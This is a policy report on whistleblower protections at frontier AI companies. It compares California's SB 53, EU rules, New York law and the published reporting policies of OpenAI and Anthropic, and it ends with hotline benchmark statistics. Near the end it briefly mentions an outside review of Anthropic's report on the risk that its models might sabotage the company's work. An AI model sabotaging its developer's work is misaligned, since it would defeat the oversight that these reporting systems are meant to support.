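SB 53 leaves two gaps in its protection of reporters. LawAI points out that an employee can use the channel with a good-faith belief, but is protected from retaliation only with "reasonable cause to believe" the claim. An honest engineer with weak evidence could therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose anonymity and have no claim under SB 53. LawAI also notes that the act does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters. Identifying them is easier if only covered employees can use the channel, because fewer people could have made the report.

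### The fight over who counts as a covered employee

Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the non-profit San Francisco Public Press. Amendments in early September 2025 removed the contractors, board members and officers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among changes made to meet opponents' concerns, and notes that this excludes outside auditors and red-teamers, the specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

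Critics see the exclusion of outside testers as especially damaging. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that evaluation firms are best placed to oversee models because they don't share the developer's incentives. (Koch founded AIWI.) A developer can now use a non-disclosure agreement to stop such a firm from taking an ignored warning to the board or a regulator. Some contractors might persuade a court that they are employees, especially if they work full-time for one company on long contracts, but few people would want to risk their careers on that argument.

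Which employees the law covers depends on how courts read "responsible for". LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only the team that handles catastrophic risks.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the final text to the Public Press. He said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. This is a reasonable argument for limiting who may take confidential information to outsiders, but a poor one for limiting who may use an internal channel, because a contractor who writes to the company's own handlers reveals nothing to anyone else. LawAI offers a better defence, that the people responsible for handling safety incidents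 are likely to make the best-informed reports.

Business groups wanted the whistleblower section to be even narrower. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that existing law already protected people who reported illegal acts, and that this standard was clear to everyone. They said "substantial danger" is too subjective because researchers can honestly disagree about what is risky. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, considers its boldest step to be protecting people who report dangers that break no law, and said this was the first such protection he knew of. The Public Press found older examples in federal law for aviation, cars and railways.

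SB 53 protects covered employees who report a violation of its transparency rules, even if no one has been hurt. The Public Press reported that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, the law protects people only after someone has been hurt, but this confuses the incidents that define a covered employee's job with the matters the employee may report. Other employees have protection too. LawAI explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of SB 53 to a manager, to a colleague with authority to investigate, or to the government. A recruiter at the same company who came across the skipped test could therefore report it with protection. The recruiter could not rely on that law to report a model that was dangerous but legal.

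### The EU's seven days and three months

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets minimum standards that national laws put into effect and may exceed. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It must also appoint an impartial person or department to follow up diligently on the report, stay in contact with the whistleblower and ask for more information where necessary.

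The three months for feedback run from the acknowledgement, so a company that acknowledges a report the same day must give feedback nearly a week sooner than one that waits until the seventh day. If the company sends no acknowledgement, the three months start when the seven days are up, so it gets no more time than if it had acknowledged the report on the last day.

The Directive requires public authorities to tell a whistleblower the final outcome of an investigation, but a company's feedback doesn't have to include the outcome. A company could write after three months that it had interviewed four people and planned to interview two more, without sending any further update.

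The Directive is stricter than SB 53 on confidentiality. Unless the reporter explicitly consents, only authorised handlers may learn the reporter's identity or any information that could reveal it. In the skipped-test case, that information would include the engineer's wording in the group chat and perhaps the reporter's access to the launch records, which only eight people have. Disclosure is also allowed where the law requires it in an official investigation or court case, but the reporter must normally be told first.

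The EU Directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept and follow up anonymous reports. An anonymous reporter who is later identified is still protected against retaliation, on the same conditions as anyone else. The Directive also protects the names of reporters who give them. California does little to protect those names, but it guarantees some AI employees an anonymous channel.

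The EU also protects far more people, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former employees, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. But companies don't have to open their internal channels to anyone except their own workers, so a contractor at an AI company in Paris may be fully protected against retaliation but have no internal channel to use.

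In a retaliation case, the whistleblower has to prove only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes that the report caused the harm, and the company must show that it had "duly justified grounds" for its action. This first step is easier than in California, where the employee has to show that the report contributed to the harm. Once the employee has shown that, California holds the company to a higher standard of proof.

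Member states must penalise companies for retaliating, obstructing reports, bringing vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers or revealing their identity. They don't have to penalise missed deadlines, though national law may do so. A company that delays also risks the whistleblower taking the report elsewhere. Whistleblowers can go straight to a public authority at any time, and those who have told both the company and an authority can go to the press with legal protection if neither takes appropriate action in time.

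### How the AI Act comes in

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection and network security. Breaches also include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, which could help an engineer whose company ran a required test too badly to find anything. The AI Act extends the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports the Commission's position that whistleblower protection would not automatically apply to reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026. AIWI has argued that it applied earlier, because the AI Act is a product safety law and the Directive already covered product safety, but relying on that argument would be risky for a reporter.

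In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of its duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028. Conduct that someone reports as a breach of those rules before then may not yet be one. The delay does not affect the example, which concerns a general-purpose model. The European Commission began enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological risks, so an engineer could now plausibly report a skipped biological test as a breach of the AI Act.

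### The AI Office as a rival to the company's hotline

Employees of AI companies can also write to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Its reporting channel opened in November 2025 to anyone with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors and shareholders. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can follow their case and answer questions anonymously. The office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days, to state within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

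The EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel matters to companies because it shows employees what a good channel looks like. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that three dedicated staff receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying details with third parties. AIWI, which had given some input on the channel's policies, praised these commitments but acknowledged that it could not verify them in practice. People outside the EU, such as a Californian engineer whose company hotline hasn't responded, can also report anonymously through the channel, though they get no EU protection against retaliation.

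### Two American periods of 120 days

US federal law sets no general deadline for answering an internal report, but two federal agencies use a 120-day period that affects how long a reporter or a company can safely wait.

One deadline comes from the SEC's whistleblower programme, which pays people whose information leads to large penalties. If an employee tells the company first and gives the SEC the same information within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. The employee therefore stays ahead of any colleague who contacts the SEC in the meantime. If the company investigates and gives its findings to the SEC, the employee can get credit for those too. The SEC introduced this rule in 2011 and kept it when it revised the programme in 2020. The rule protects only the claim to an award. After *Digital Realty*, an employee who waits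 for the company to act has no Dodd-Frank protection against retaliation until they contact the SEC.

The other deadline is the Justice Department's, for companies that report their own crimes. Debevoise still described this option as available in March 2026. The deadline is an outer limit, and the company must also report as soon as reasonably practicable, so one that has established the facts by day 30 can't safely wait another three months.

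### New York and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, adds little to a company's duties towards people who report concerns internally. The version the state legislature passed earlier that year protected employees and contractors from retaliation, but the California Assembly committee noted that it did not establish internal reporting mechanisms, unlike SB 53. Hochul then negotiated changes with the bill's sponsors. According to the Public Press, New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI employees.

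That existing law is broader than California's in some ways. LawAI explains that the law extends to contractors and covers substantial dangers to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law, without SB 53's threshold of more than 50 victims. A New York employee who gives a warning may therefore be better protected than a Californian one but have no right to an answer.

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It had not become law when Luskin compared it with SB 53 that October. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors across the industry from retaliation if they report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith. A report would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths to qualify. The bill would also void agreements that force these workers into private arbitration,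 but it would not set a deadline for a company to reply or investigate.

The state laws could also be weakened. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

### The skipped test, with dates

Suppose the engineer files the report about the missing biological test on Monday 2 March 2026. The deadlines depend on where the engineer works and in what role.

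| Reporter | What the company owes | Protection against retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer in California, employed by a large frontier developer | Updates every month, from about 2 April; a report to officers and directors at least quarterly | SB 53 and California's general law |
| Other employee of that developer in California | The same only if the company opens the channel to all staff | General law, for suspected violations |
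| Contractor in California | Nothing under SB 53 | None under either law, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
| Engineer in an EU country | Acknowledgement by 9 March and feedback by about 9 June, if the Directive or national law covers the subject | On the same condition |
| Employee in New York | No fixed deadline | The state's general law, which includes dangers |

The condition in the EU row matters because on 2 March the Directive did not yet automatically cover breaches of the AI Act. The engineer would have needed another legal basis, such as consumer protection or a broader national law. If the engineer had filed the same report on Monday 3 August, the AI Act would have provided that basis, with the acknowledgement due by 10 August and the feedback by about 10 November.

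Neither regime applies in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. British law protects employees who report dangers to health and safety but sets no general deadline for an employer to reply.

The SEC's and the Justice Department's periods both end on 30 June, 120 days after the report. The Californian engineer should have received monthly updates in early April, May and June, and can use them to judge, before the SEC's period ends, whether the company is taking the matter seriously. The SEC's period matters only if the case involves securities law, and the Justice Department's matters only if someone may have committed a crime.

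The board might be the last to learn about the missing test. If the company counts by calendar quarter and had already sent its directors the first quarter's reports in February, it could wait until 30 June to tell them, when the model would have been on sale for four months.

### No rule on who investigates

None of these laws requires the investigator to understand AI. The Directive calls for an impartial person or department "competent for following-up on the reports", but in context "competent" seems to mean assigned to the task rather than skilled at it. The Directive requires public authorities, but not companies, to train the staff who handle reports. SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" process and does not define the word. LawAI worries that this would let a company assign the process to its in-house lawyers or to an executive whom a report might accuse. An engineer could argue that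 a process is not reasonable, or a follow-up not diligent, if nobody involved can read an evaluation log. A court might agree, but it would rule long after the launch.

Governments have begun to hire AI experts, though they don't require the same expertise of companies. A panel of 60 independent scientists helps the AI Office and national authorities enforce the AI Act. Ganz and Koch report that California's attorney general is recruiting an AI expert. They also cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a leading AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people responded, and AIWI, as an organisation for whistleblowers, is likely to attract sceptical respondents.

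A company could therefore meet every deadline and still reach the wrong conclusion. For example, it might acknowledge the engineer's report on 3 March and appoint an impartial employment lawyer, who asks the research director whether the new model is nearly identical to its predecessor. The director says it is. The lawyer has no way to check this, finds the complaint not substantiated and sends the engineer updates on time until June.

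## What AI companies' written policies promise

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires, including an investigator who understands the technology. Until October 2024, no leading AI developer had published its whistleblowing policy, so outsiders could not check whether any of them made such promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published theirs. OpenAI sets deadlines for some reports and assigns reports to a compliance team, which has to look elsewhere for technical help. Anthropic assigns them to a technical executive, with no deadlines.

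### How the policies became public

In 2024 OpenAI was criticised for exit agreements that barred departing employees from disparaging the company and put their equity at risk. That June, employees published an open letter on whistleblower protections, now known as Right to Warn. They demanded a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise (quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*). Neither published policy promises such a process. Both companies run anonymous hotlines, but reports go first to the company's own people, and employees largely have to trust that they will stay anonymous.

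OpenAI opened its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). In October it published a three-page policy. Under that version, OpenAI investigated alleged misconduct but referred concerns about research or launch decisions to the teams responsible for them. The engineer's report about the skipped test could therefore have gone to the team that skipped it, unless a handler classed it as a breach of company policy. OpenAI could choose whether to share the result with people who gave their names when reporting.

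AIWI began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories. AIWI argued that whistleblowing policies contain procedures rather than trade secrets, so companies lose nothing by publishing them. That month the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute regularly grades AI companies, urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to match OpenAI's openness.

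Anthropic published its policy that December. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had already committed the company to a process for staff to anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible breaches. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised the company for acting without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That praise is a little generous, because SB 53's rules on internal channels took effect two weeks later, although they don't require a company to publish its policy.

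OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblower policy with a thirteen-page one on 12 January 2026. Drew wrote in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the two companies' updates could push others to follow. By 3 June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its next index, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full policies.

### OpenAI's two kinds of report

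OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It divides their concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangering people at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The definition of a safety concern largely addresses the Right to Warn signatories' complaint about protections that cover only illegal acts, because the reporter doesn't have to allege that anyone broke a rule.

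OpenAI handles the two kinds very differently. When someone reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, well within the EU's seven-day limit. It checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns the case, usually to investigators from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy, then discusses the findings with HR and reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the reporter gets an update within 30 days of reporting. For some kinds of case, OpenAI may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation.

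Some of these promises are weaker than they look. OpenAI does not specify who the appropriate manager is when a complaint accuses a research director, and "alignment" could mean anything from hearing the result to changing it. The follow-up check happens too early to catch a bad annual review. OpenAI's examples of cases that qualify for this check are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, so an engineer who reported a skipped test might never get one.

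At OpenAI, Compliance reviews AI safety concerns with subject experts. They may conclude that the right people have made, or are making, the decision. Otherwise they may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for these steps. It promises anonymous reporters that Compliance will tell them when the review has ended, and it states that the process "is not considered a formal investigation".

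Compliance tries to establish whether the right decision-makers had enough information, not whether they decided correctly. In the skipped-test case, it might find that the research director had the authority to approve the launch, knew the test was missing and had read the team's argument that the two models were nearly identical. Compliance could then close the concern without anyone running the test. But OpenAI's wording also allows a stricter reviewer to conclude that nobody had enough information without the test result.

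There are reasons to keep such reviews informal. Many safety disputes involve no wrongdoing, and a formal investigation would put a colleague under suspicion for an honest technical judgement, which might make staff hesitate to voice doubts. Informality may also help a reporter who later sues, because a company that describes a review as an aid to its safety decisions will find it harder to argue that the purpose was legal advice. But these reasons don't justify the missing deadline, since an informal review should be easier to finish on time.

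### Which kind is the skipped test?

OpenAI gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of an AI safety concern, but it also lists *intentional* violations of its policies on AI development and testing as misconduct. Suppose an engineer reports that a team lead skipped a test the framework requires. If the lead skipped it on purpose, the report counts as misconduct and gets an investigation. If the lead misread the framework, it counts as a safety concern and gets a review. Neither the engineer nor the people handling the report can know which applies until someone has investigated.

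SB 53 may resolve the question in the engineer's favour. Under the act, skipping a required test can be illegal whatever the team lead intended, and OpenAI treats any violation of law on AI testing as misconduct. On that reading, most reported breaches of the Preparedness Framework should get the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update. OpenAI doesn't explain who chooses between the two procedures or how a reporter could challenge that choice. An engineer would do well to describe the missing test as both a suspected violation of law and a safety concern.

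OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. This is sensible advice for a dispute over research priorities, but it is less suitable when a biological test is missing, because good intentions do not replace the test.

### A missing ban on unmasking reporters

In 2024, OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 policy contains no such ban. Instead, OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would identify the reporter, and promises to respect requests for anonymity. The metadata limit is a technical protection, but it would not stop a team lead from guessing who made a report. OpenAI might still treat an attempt to identify a reporter as retaliation and punish it, since its definition of retaliation includes adverse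 action meant to discourage people from speaking up, but the old ban was simpler and easier to enforce.

OpenAI promises strict confidentiality to employees in the EU who give their names when they report, as the Directive requires. Elsewhere, it promises to share information only with a limited number of people who need to know. OpenAI could extend the stronger promise to its staff in California by moving one paragraph from the appendix to the main text.

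OpenAI lets staff report misconduct to its security investigators, among others. Its security teams also investigate some cases of leaking to the media, improperly accessing systems and removing internal information, all of which OpenAI counts as misconduct. An engineer who had saved a copy of the launch records might therefore be reporting to the people who would investigate the copying. OpenAI makes an exception for taking documents where the law protects it, but few engineers could judge without a lawyer whether the exception applies.

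### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that a separate internal policy covers violations of law, other company policies and its standards. It has not published that policy. Outsiders can therefore see how Anthropic would handle a report that it skipped a test required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not how it would handle a complaint that a model is dangerous despite passing every required test.

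Changes to the framework also change what staff can report under the published policy. Anthropic issued four versions of the framework between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and the last revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. An investigator would first have to establish which version applied on the day of the launch. If Anthropic drops a commitment, employees can no longer use this policy to report a breach of it. The Future of Life Institute criticised the February rewrite for retreating from an earlier commitment to pause.

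Breaches of a framework can be minor and arguable. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of a model's autonomy without formally updating its policy, which an ambiguous clause required on one reading. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Someone ruling on a report about the replaced tests would need to understand both the clause and the tests.

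By default, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer investigates reports. The best argument for this choice is that the officer knows the company's safety framework and has ready access to people who know the models. Anthropic also told the Future of Life Institute that its reporting function includes dedicated AI experts. OpenAI said only that it has the authority to consult internal experts.

But the officer is also the executive responsible for the framework, so a finding that Anthropic broke it would partly concern the officer's own work. According to AIWI, the officer in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. The policy published that month sent reports about the officer's conduct to Anthropic's president. The version revised in February 2026 lets the person reporting choose another leader. This is an improvement, but the engineer would need to know which leaders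 had approved the launch to choose well.

When Anthropic posted the revision on 24 March, it announced that it had also added a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches. The engineer could use it to ask whether a team may rely on a predecessor's test results, and might get an answer the same day without accusing anyone. But Anthropic guarantees anonymity only inside its hotline tool, so an engineer who asks in person and later files an anonymous report about the same launch will be easy to identify.

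Anthropic promises to act "promptly" on reports but sets no deadline. If SB 53's rules for large developers apply to Anthropic, a covered employee who files a report would at least be entitled to monthly updates.

Anthropic also asks whistleblowers to leave sensitive technical details out of their reports. This is understandable, since an outside firm, NAVEX, supplies the hotline tool, and a description of a weapons test could be dangerous. Someone reporting a missing document can still name the launch and let the investigator look up the record. But someone who thinks a test was badly designed may be unable to explain the flaw without the details, and may have to give up anonymity to discuss them in person.

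The table compares the two companies' written promises. "None stated" means the published policy doesn't mention a practice, though the company may have one.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Aims to acknowledge in 2 business days; update within 30 days | None stated | "Promptly" |
| Anonymity | Through the Integrity Line, with two-way messages | Same | Guaranteed only inside the hotline tool |
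| Who investigates | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance reviews; no formal investigation | Responsible Scaling Officer by default |
| Technical expertise | None stated | Subject experts | The officer, plus AI experts in the reporting function |
| Conflicts of interest | Check before assigning the case | None stated | Reporter may choose another leader |
| Appeal | None stated | None stated | None stated |
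| Board reporting | May notify the Audit Committee of serious allegations | May escalate to the Safety and Security Committee | Quarterly updates |

Anthropic's arrangement would probably produce a competent answer about the skipped test sooner, as long as the officer had no part in the launch. If the officer had approved the exception, OpenAI's Compliance team would be the safer recipient, provided it found an expert who was also uninvolved. A company could combine the two by having a compliance officer run the case and keep to the deadlines while a specialist from another team judges the technical question, but neither policy guarantees this.

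### What other companies disclose

Google DeepMind relies on Google's Code of Conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. Google has given further details in response to Future of Life Institute surveys. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the institute's Max Tegmark had cited Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. But answering a survey is weaker disclosure than publishing the rules, because employees can't hold the people handling their reports to a survey answer. Google DeepMind reported no changes in 2026.

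Meta shares its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy only with its own personnel, but summarises it in a public code of conduct. It told the Future of Life Institute that it is developing a further procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic dangers. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. That would put technically informed people in charge, but the Chief AI Officer may have a strong interest in the launches that employees complain about, so Meta would need a rule for such cases.

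xAI has published no policy. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a private one, which applied only to xAI employees. It did not answer the 2026 survey, the first it had missed. Mistral, the French developer, states that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel but has not published the policy either.

The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, which it does not grade, alongside Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that are highly open about internal reporting, in some cases publishing annual statistics. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published figures on whistleblowing cases. AI developers would be following an existing practice if they did the same.

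### How the Future of Life Institute scored the policies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index rates each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. The institute took most of the items from ISO's guidelines, the EU Directive and the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines, and added some on AI safety. The items fall into five groups, and the overall score appears to be the average of the group scores. The institute relied on published documents and the companies' survey answers, and scored an item zero if it had no information.

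| Group of items | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 each, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. The scores are low mostly because these companies have published little about how they handle reports. As a French employer, Mistral must acknowledge reports within seven days under the law that implements the EU Directive, but it scored zero on that item because it has not publicly promised to do so.

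The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI promises it through the Integrity Line. A ten on that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI tens for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time, but OpenAI's policy sets those deadlines only in its procedure for misconduct. If the assessment covered only AI safety concerns, OpenAI would lose both tens and its score would fall to about 4.6. Google's score is based largely on the company's own description of rules that outsiders cannot read. According to AIWI, another evaluation, of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands, ranked Google in the bottom three.

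On individual items, Anthropic scored ten for the resources and expertise of its investigators and zero for both deadlines. OpenAI scored five for expertise and three for having an impartial recipient. Two of OpenAI's survey answers seemed to contradict each other. It said that its investigators could engage outside experts without approval, but when asked how they obtain technical expertise, it did not select the option of a budget for outside AI experts that needs no management approval. Without a budget, investigators with the authority to engage an outside specialist still would not get one to examine the two models.

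Every company scored zero on monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after a case closes, and on measuring how well its system works. Only Google scored above zero on appeals, with five out of ten.

A separate panel of seven experts graded the companies' governance as a whole, giving Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. These grades also cover corporate structure and the treatment of past whistleblowers, so they don't measure the policies alone.

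### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI

AIWI worked with lawyers and whistleblowing scholars to examine OpenAI's 2024 policy, and sent the company 13 recommendations. In January 2026, AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy had significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. It welcomed the stronger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety concerns, and the new timelines. It is unclear how much AIWI influenced these changes, since OpenAI had told it that a revision was already under way.

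AIWI also compared the policy with SB 53 and found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, annual notice of employees' rights or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these in practice. The policy seems to go beyond the act on one point. OpenAI doesn't restrict the anonymous channel to covered employees, so the recruiter who came across the skipped test could use it too.

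AIWI also found no way for a reporter who loses confidence in the people handling a case to appeal or to take it directly to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI did not commit to monitoring the system or publishing results. AIWI questioned whether the promise of no retaliation gives employees any protection they could enforce beyond what the law already provides. American technology companies usually employ people at will, which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and an employment contract may override a promise in a policy.

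AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published, but it was compared with only one other policy, which was partial. AIWI's view is also not fully independent of the Future of Life Institute's, because AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies and used the institute's data in its own assessment.

### From promises to conduct

Employees can learn from a written policy what they may ask for, and can quote it when a handler doesn't follow it, but they can't tell from it whether the company keeps its word. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. In Meta's case, it considered the policy scores reasonable but thought the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

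Employees may not know the policy or may not trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors of frontier AI companies and found that a large share did not know or understand their internal reporting systems. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using an official channel. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. A company could easily check whether this happens and, if it does, stop the notifications. AIWI does not give the number of interviews, and people who talk to a whistleblower organisation may trust their employer less than their colleagues do.

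Records of outcomes are a better test of a company's reporting system than its written policy. AIWI's campaign asks companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, what share are anonymous, how many complaints of retaliation they receive, and how many whistleblowers later leave. AIWI found no major AI company that publishes these figures. Anthropic has come closest, with a promise to monitor compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews. AIWI notes that Anthropic has also informally shared some information about use of the system with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

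METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. It lists the further details METR's reviewers requested, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Other outside reviewers could ask the same question before relying on a company's safety claims, but a "no" could mean either that nobody had a concern or that nobody trusted the company's hotline.

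## What hotline records show about speed, anonymity and outcomes

No major AI developer publishes figures on its internal reports, so no public dataset shows how AI companies handle them. The Future of Life Institute surveyed developers in 2025 and asked about deadlines and access to experts, but not about cases. The available figures describe companies in general.

The largest collection of hotline records is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees received in 2025. The data come from NAVEX's own customers, and because NAVEX sells hotlines, it has a commercial interest in showing that they are busy and useful. The benchmark excludes organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year, so a company whose staff distrust the hotline too much to use it doesn't appear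 in the figures.

The typical organisation received 1.65 reports for every 100 employees. At that rate, an AI company with 4,000 staff would receive about 66 a year. NAVEX sorts reports into 24 types, none of which is AI safety. A report about a skipped biological test would probably count as product quality and safety, which made up 0.69 per cent of all reports, or less than one of those 66. An AI developer would presumably get more such reports, but personnel complaints could still dominate its overall averages.

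### Closure times by type of complaint

NAVEX measures closure time in calendar days, from when an organisation receives a report to when it finishes handling it. It takes the median for each organisation and then the median of those medians, so large organisations count no more than small ones. The typical organisation took 28 days in 2025, up from 21 in 2024. One organisation in ten had a median of 88 days or more. The typical figure is higher, at 42 days, if NAVEX uses each organisation's mean instead, because a few very long cases raise a mean but hardly affect a median.

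The table gives NAVEX's 2025 figures for some types of complaint. The percentages pool the reports of all organisations.

| Type of complaint | Median days to close | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and corruption | 68 | 41% | 40% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 40 | 29% | 46% |
| Product quality and safety | 36 | 18% | 69% |
| Retaliation | 35 | 31% | 16% |
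| Workplace civility | 31 | 43% | 48% |
| Health and safety | 23 | 30% | 64% |
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 16 | 7% | 83% |

Bribery cases probably take longest because investigators have to trace documents and payments, often with specialist help. A report about a dangerous model already on sale may need as much technical work as a bribery case and as quick a response as an imminent threat.

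NAVEX suggests that the rise in closure times may reflect heavier workloads, more complex cases, or AI tools whose output a person has to check, but says its data can't identify the cause. Part of the rise may come from record-keeping. Handlers sometimes refer a case to another department and mark it closed the same day, although the investigation continues. The share of cases closed on the day they arrived fell from between 25 and 37 per cent in 2024, depending on the category, to between 15 and 25 per cent in 2025. With fewer same-day closures, the median would rise even if nobody worked more slowly. NAVEX also found that the median in North America rose from 19 days to 26, while organisations elsewhere became faster but remained slower than American ones.

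### A 15-day median with safety cases open for months

Suppose an AI company receives 25 reports in a year, four of them about safety.

| Reports | Subject | Days to close |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Various, referred to other departments and marked closed | 0 |
| 10 | Pay and rudeness | 15 |
| 6 | Harassment and expenses | 28 |
| 2 | AI safety | 150 and 200 |
| 2 | AI safety | Still open after 240 and 300 |

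The company has closed 23 cases in a median of 15 days, so it can truthfully announce a figure about half NAVEX's benchmark. The mean is 29 days, a sign of a possible problem. Neither figure includes the two open cases, because they have no closure date. For the four safety reports alone, the median will be at least 220 days. Even if each of those four had taken two years, the company's overall median would still be 15 days.

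The five referrals also make the result look better than it is. If the other departments took 40 days for each, the true median for the closed cases would be 28 days.

The company could avoid both distortions by counting a referred case as open until somebody resolves it, and by reporting safety cases separately, including how long the unresolved ones have been open. Because there are only four such cases, publishing their dates might help colleagues guess who filed them. The company could give the dates to the board and publish only a range covering several years.

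### Anonymous reporters who never come back

At the typical organisation in NAVEX's data, 55 per cent of reports in 2025 were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, found 56 per cent among its own cases. In NAVEX's data, the share was 71 per cent for web forms, 50 per cent for phone lines and 3 per cent for other routes, such as emails and conversations with managers. A company that logs only hotline reports will therefore tend to have a higher anonymous share than one that also logs conversations, even if its staff are no more afraid. A low share can also mislead. In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy did not provide for anonymous reporting, so named reports there would not show that employees felt safe giving their names.

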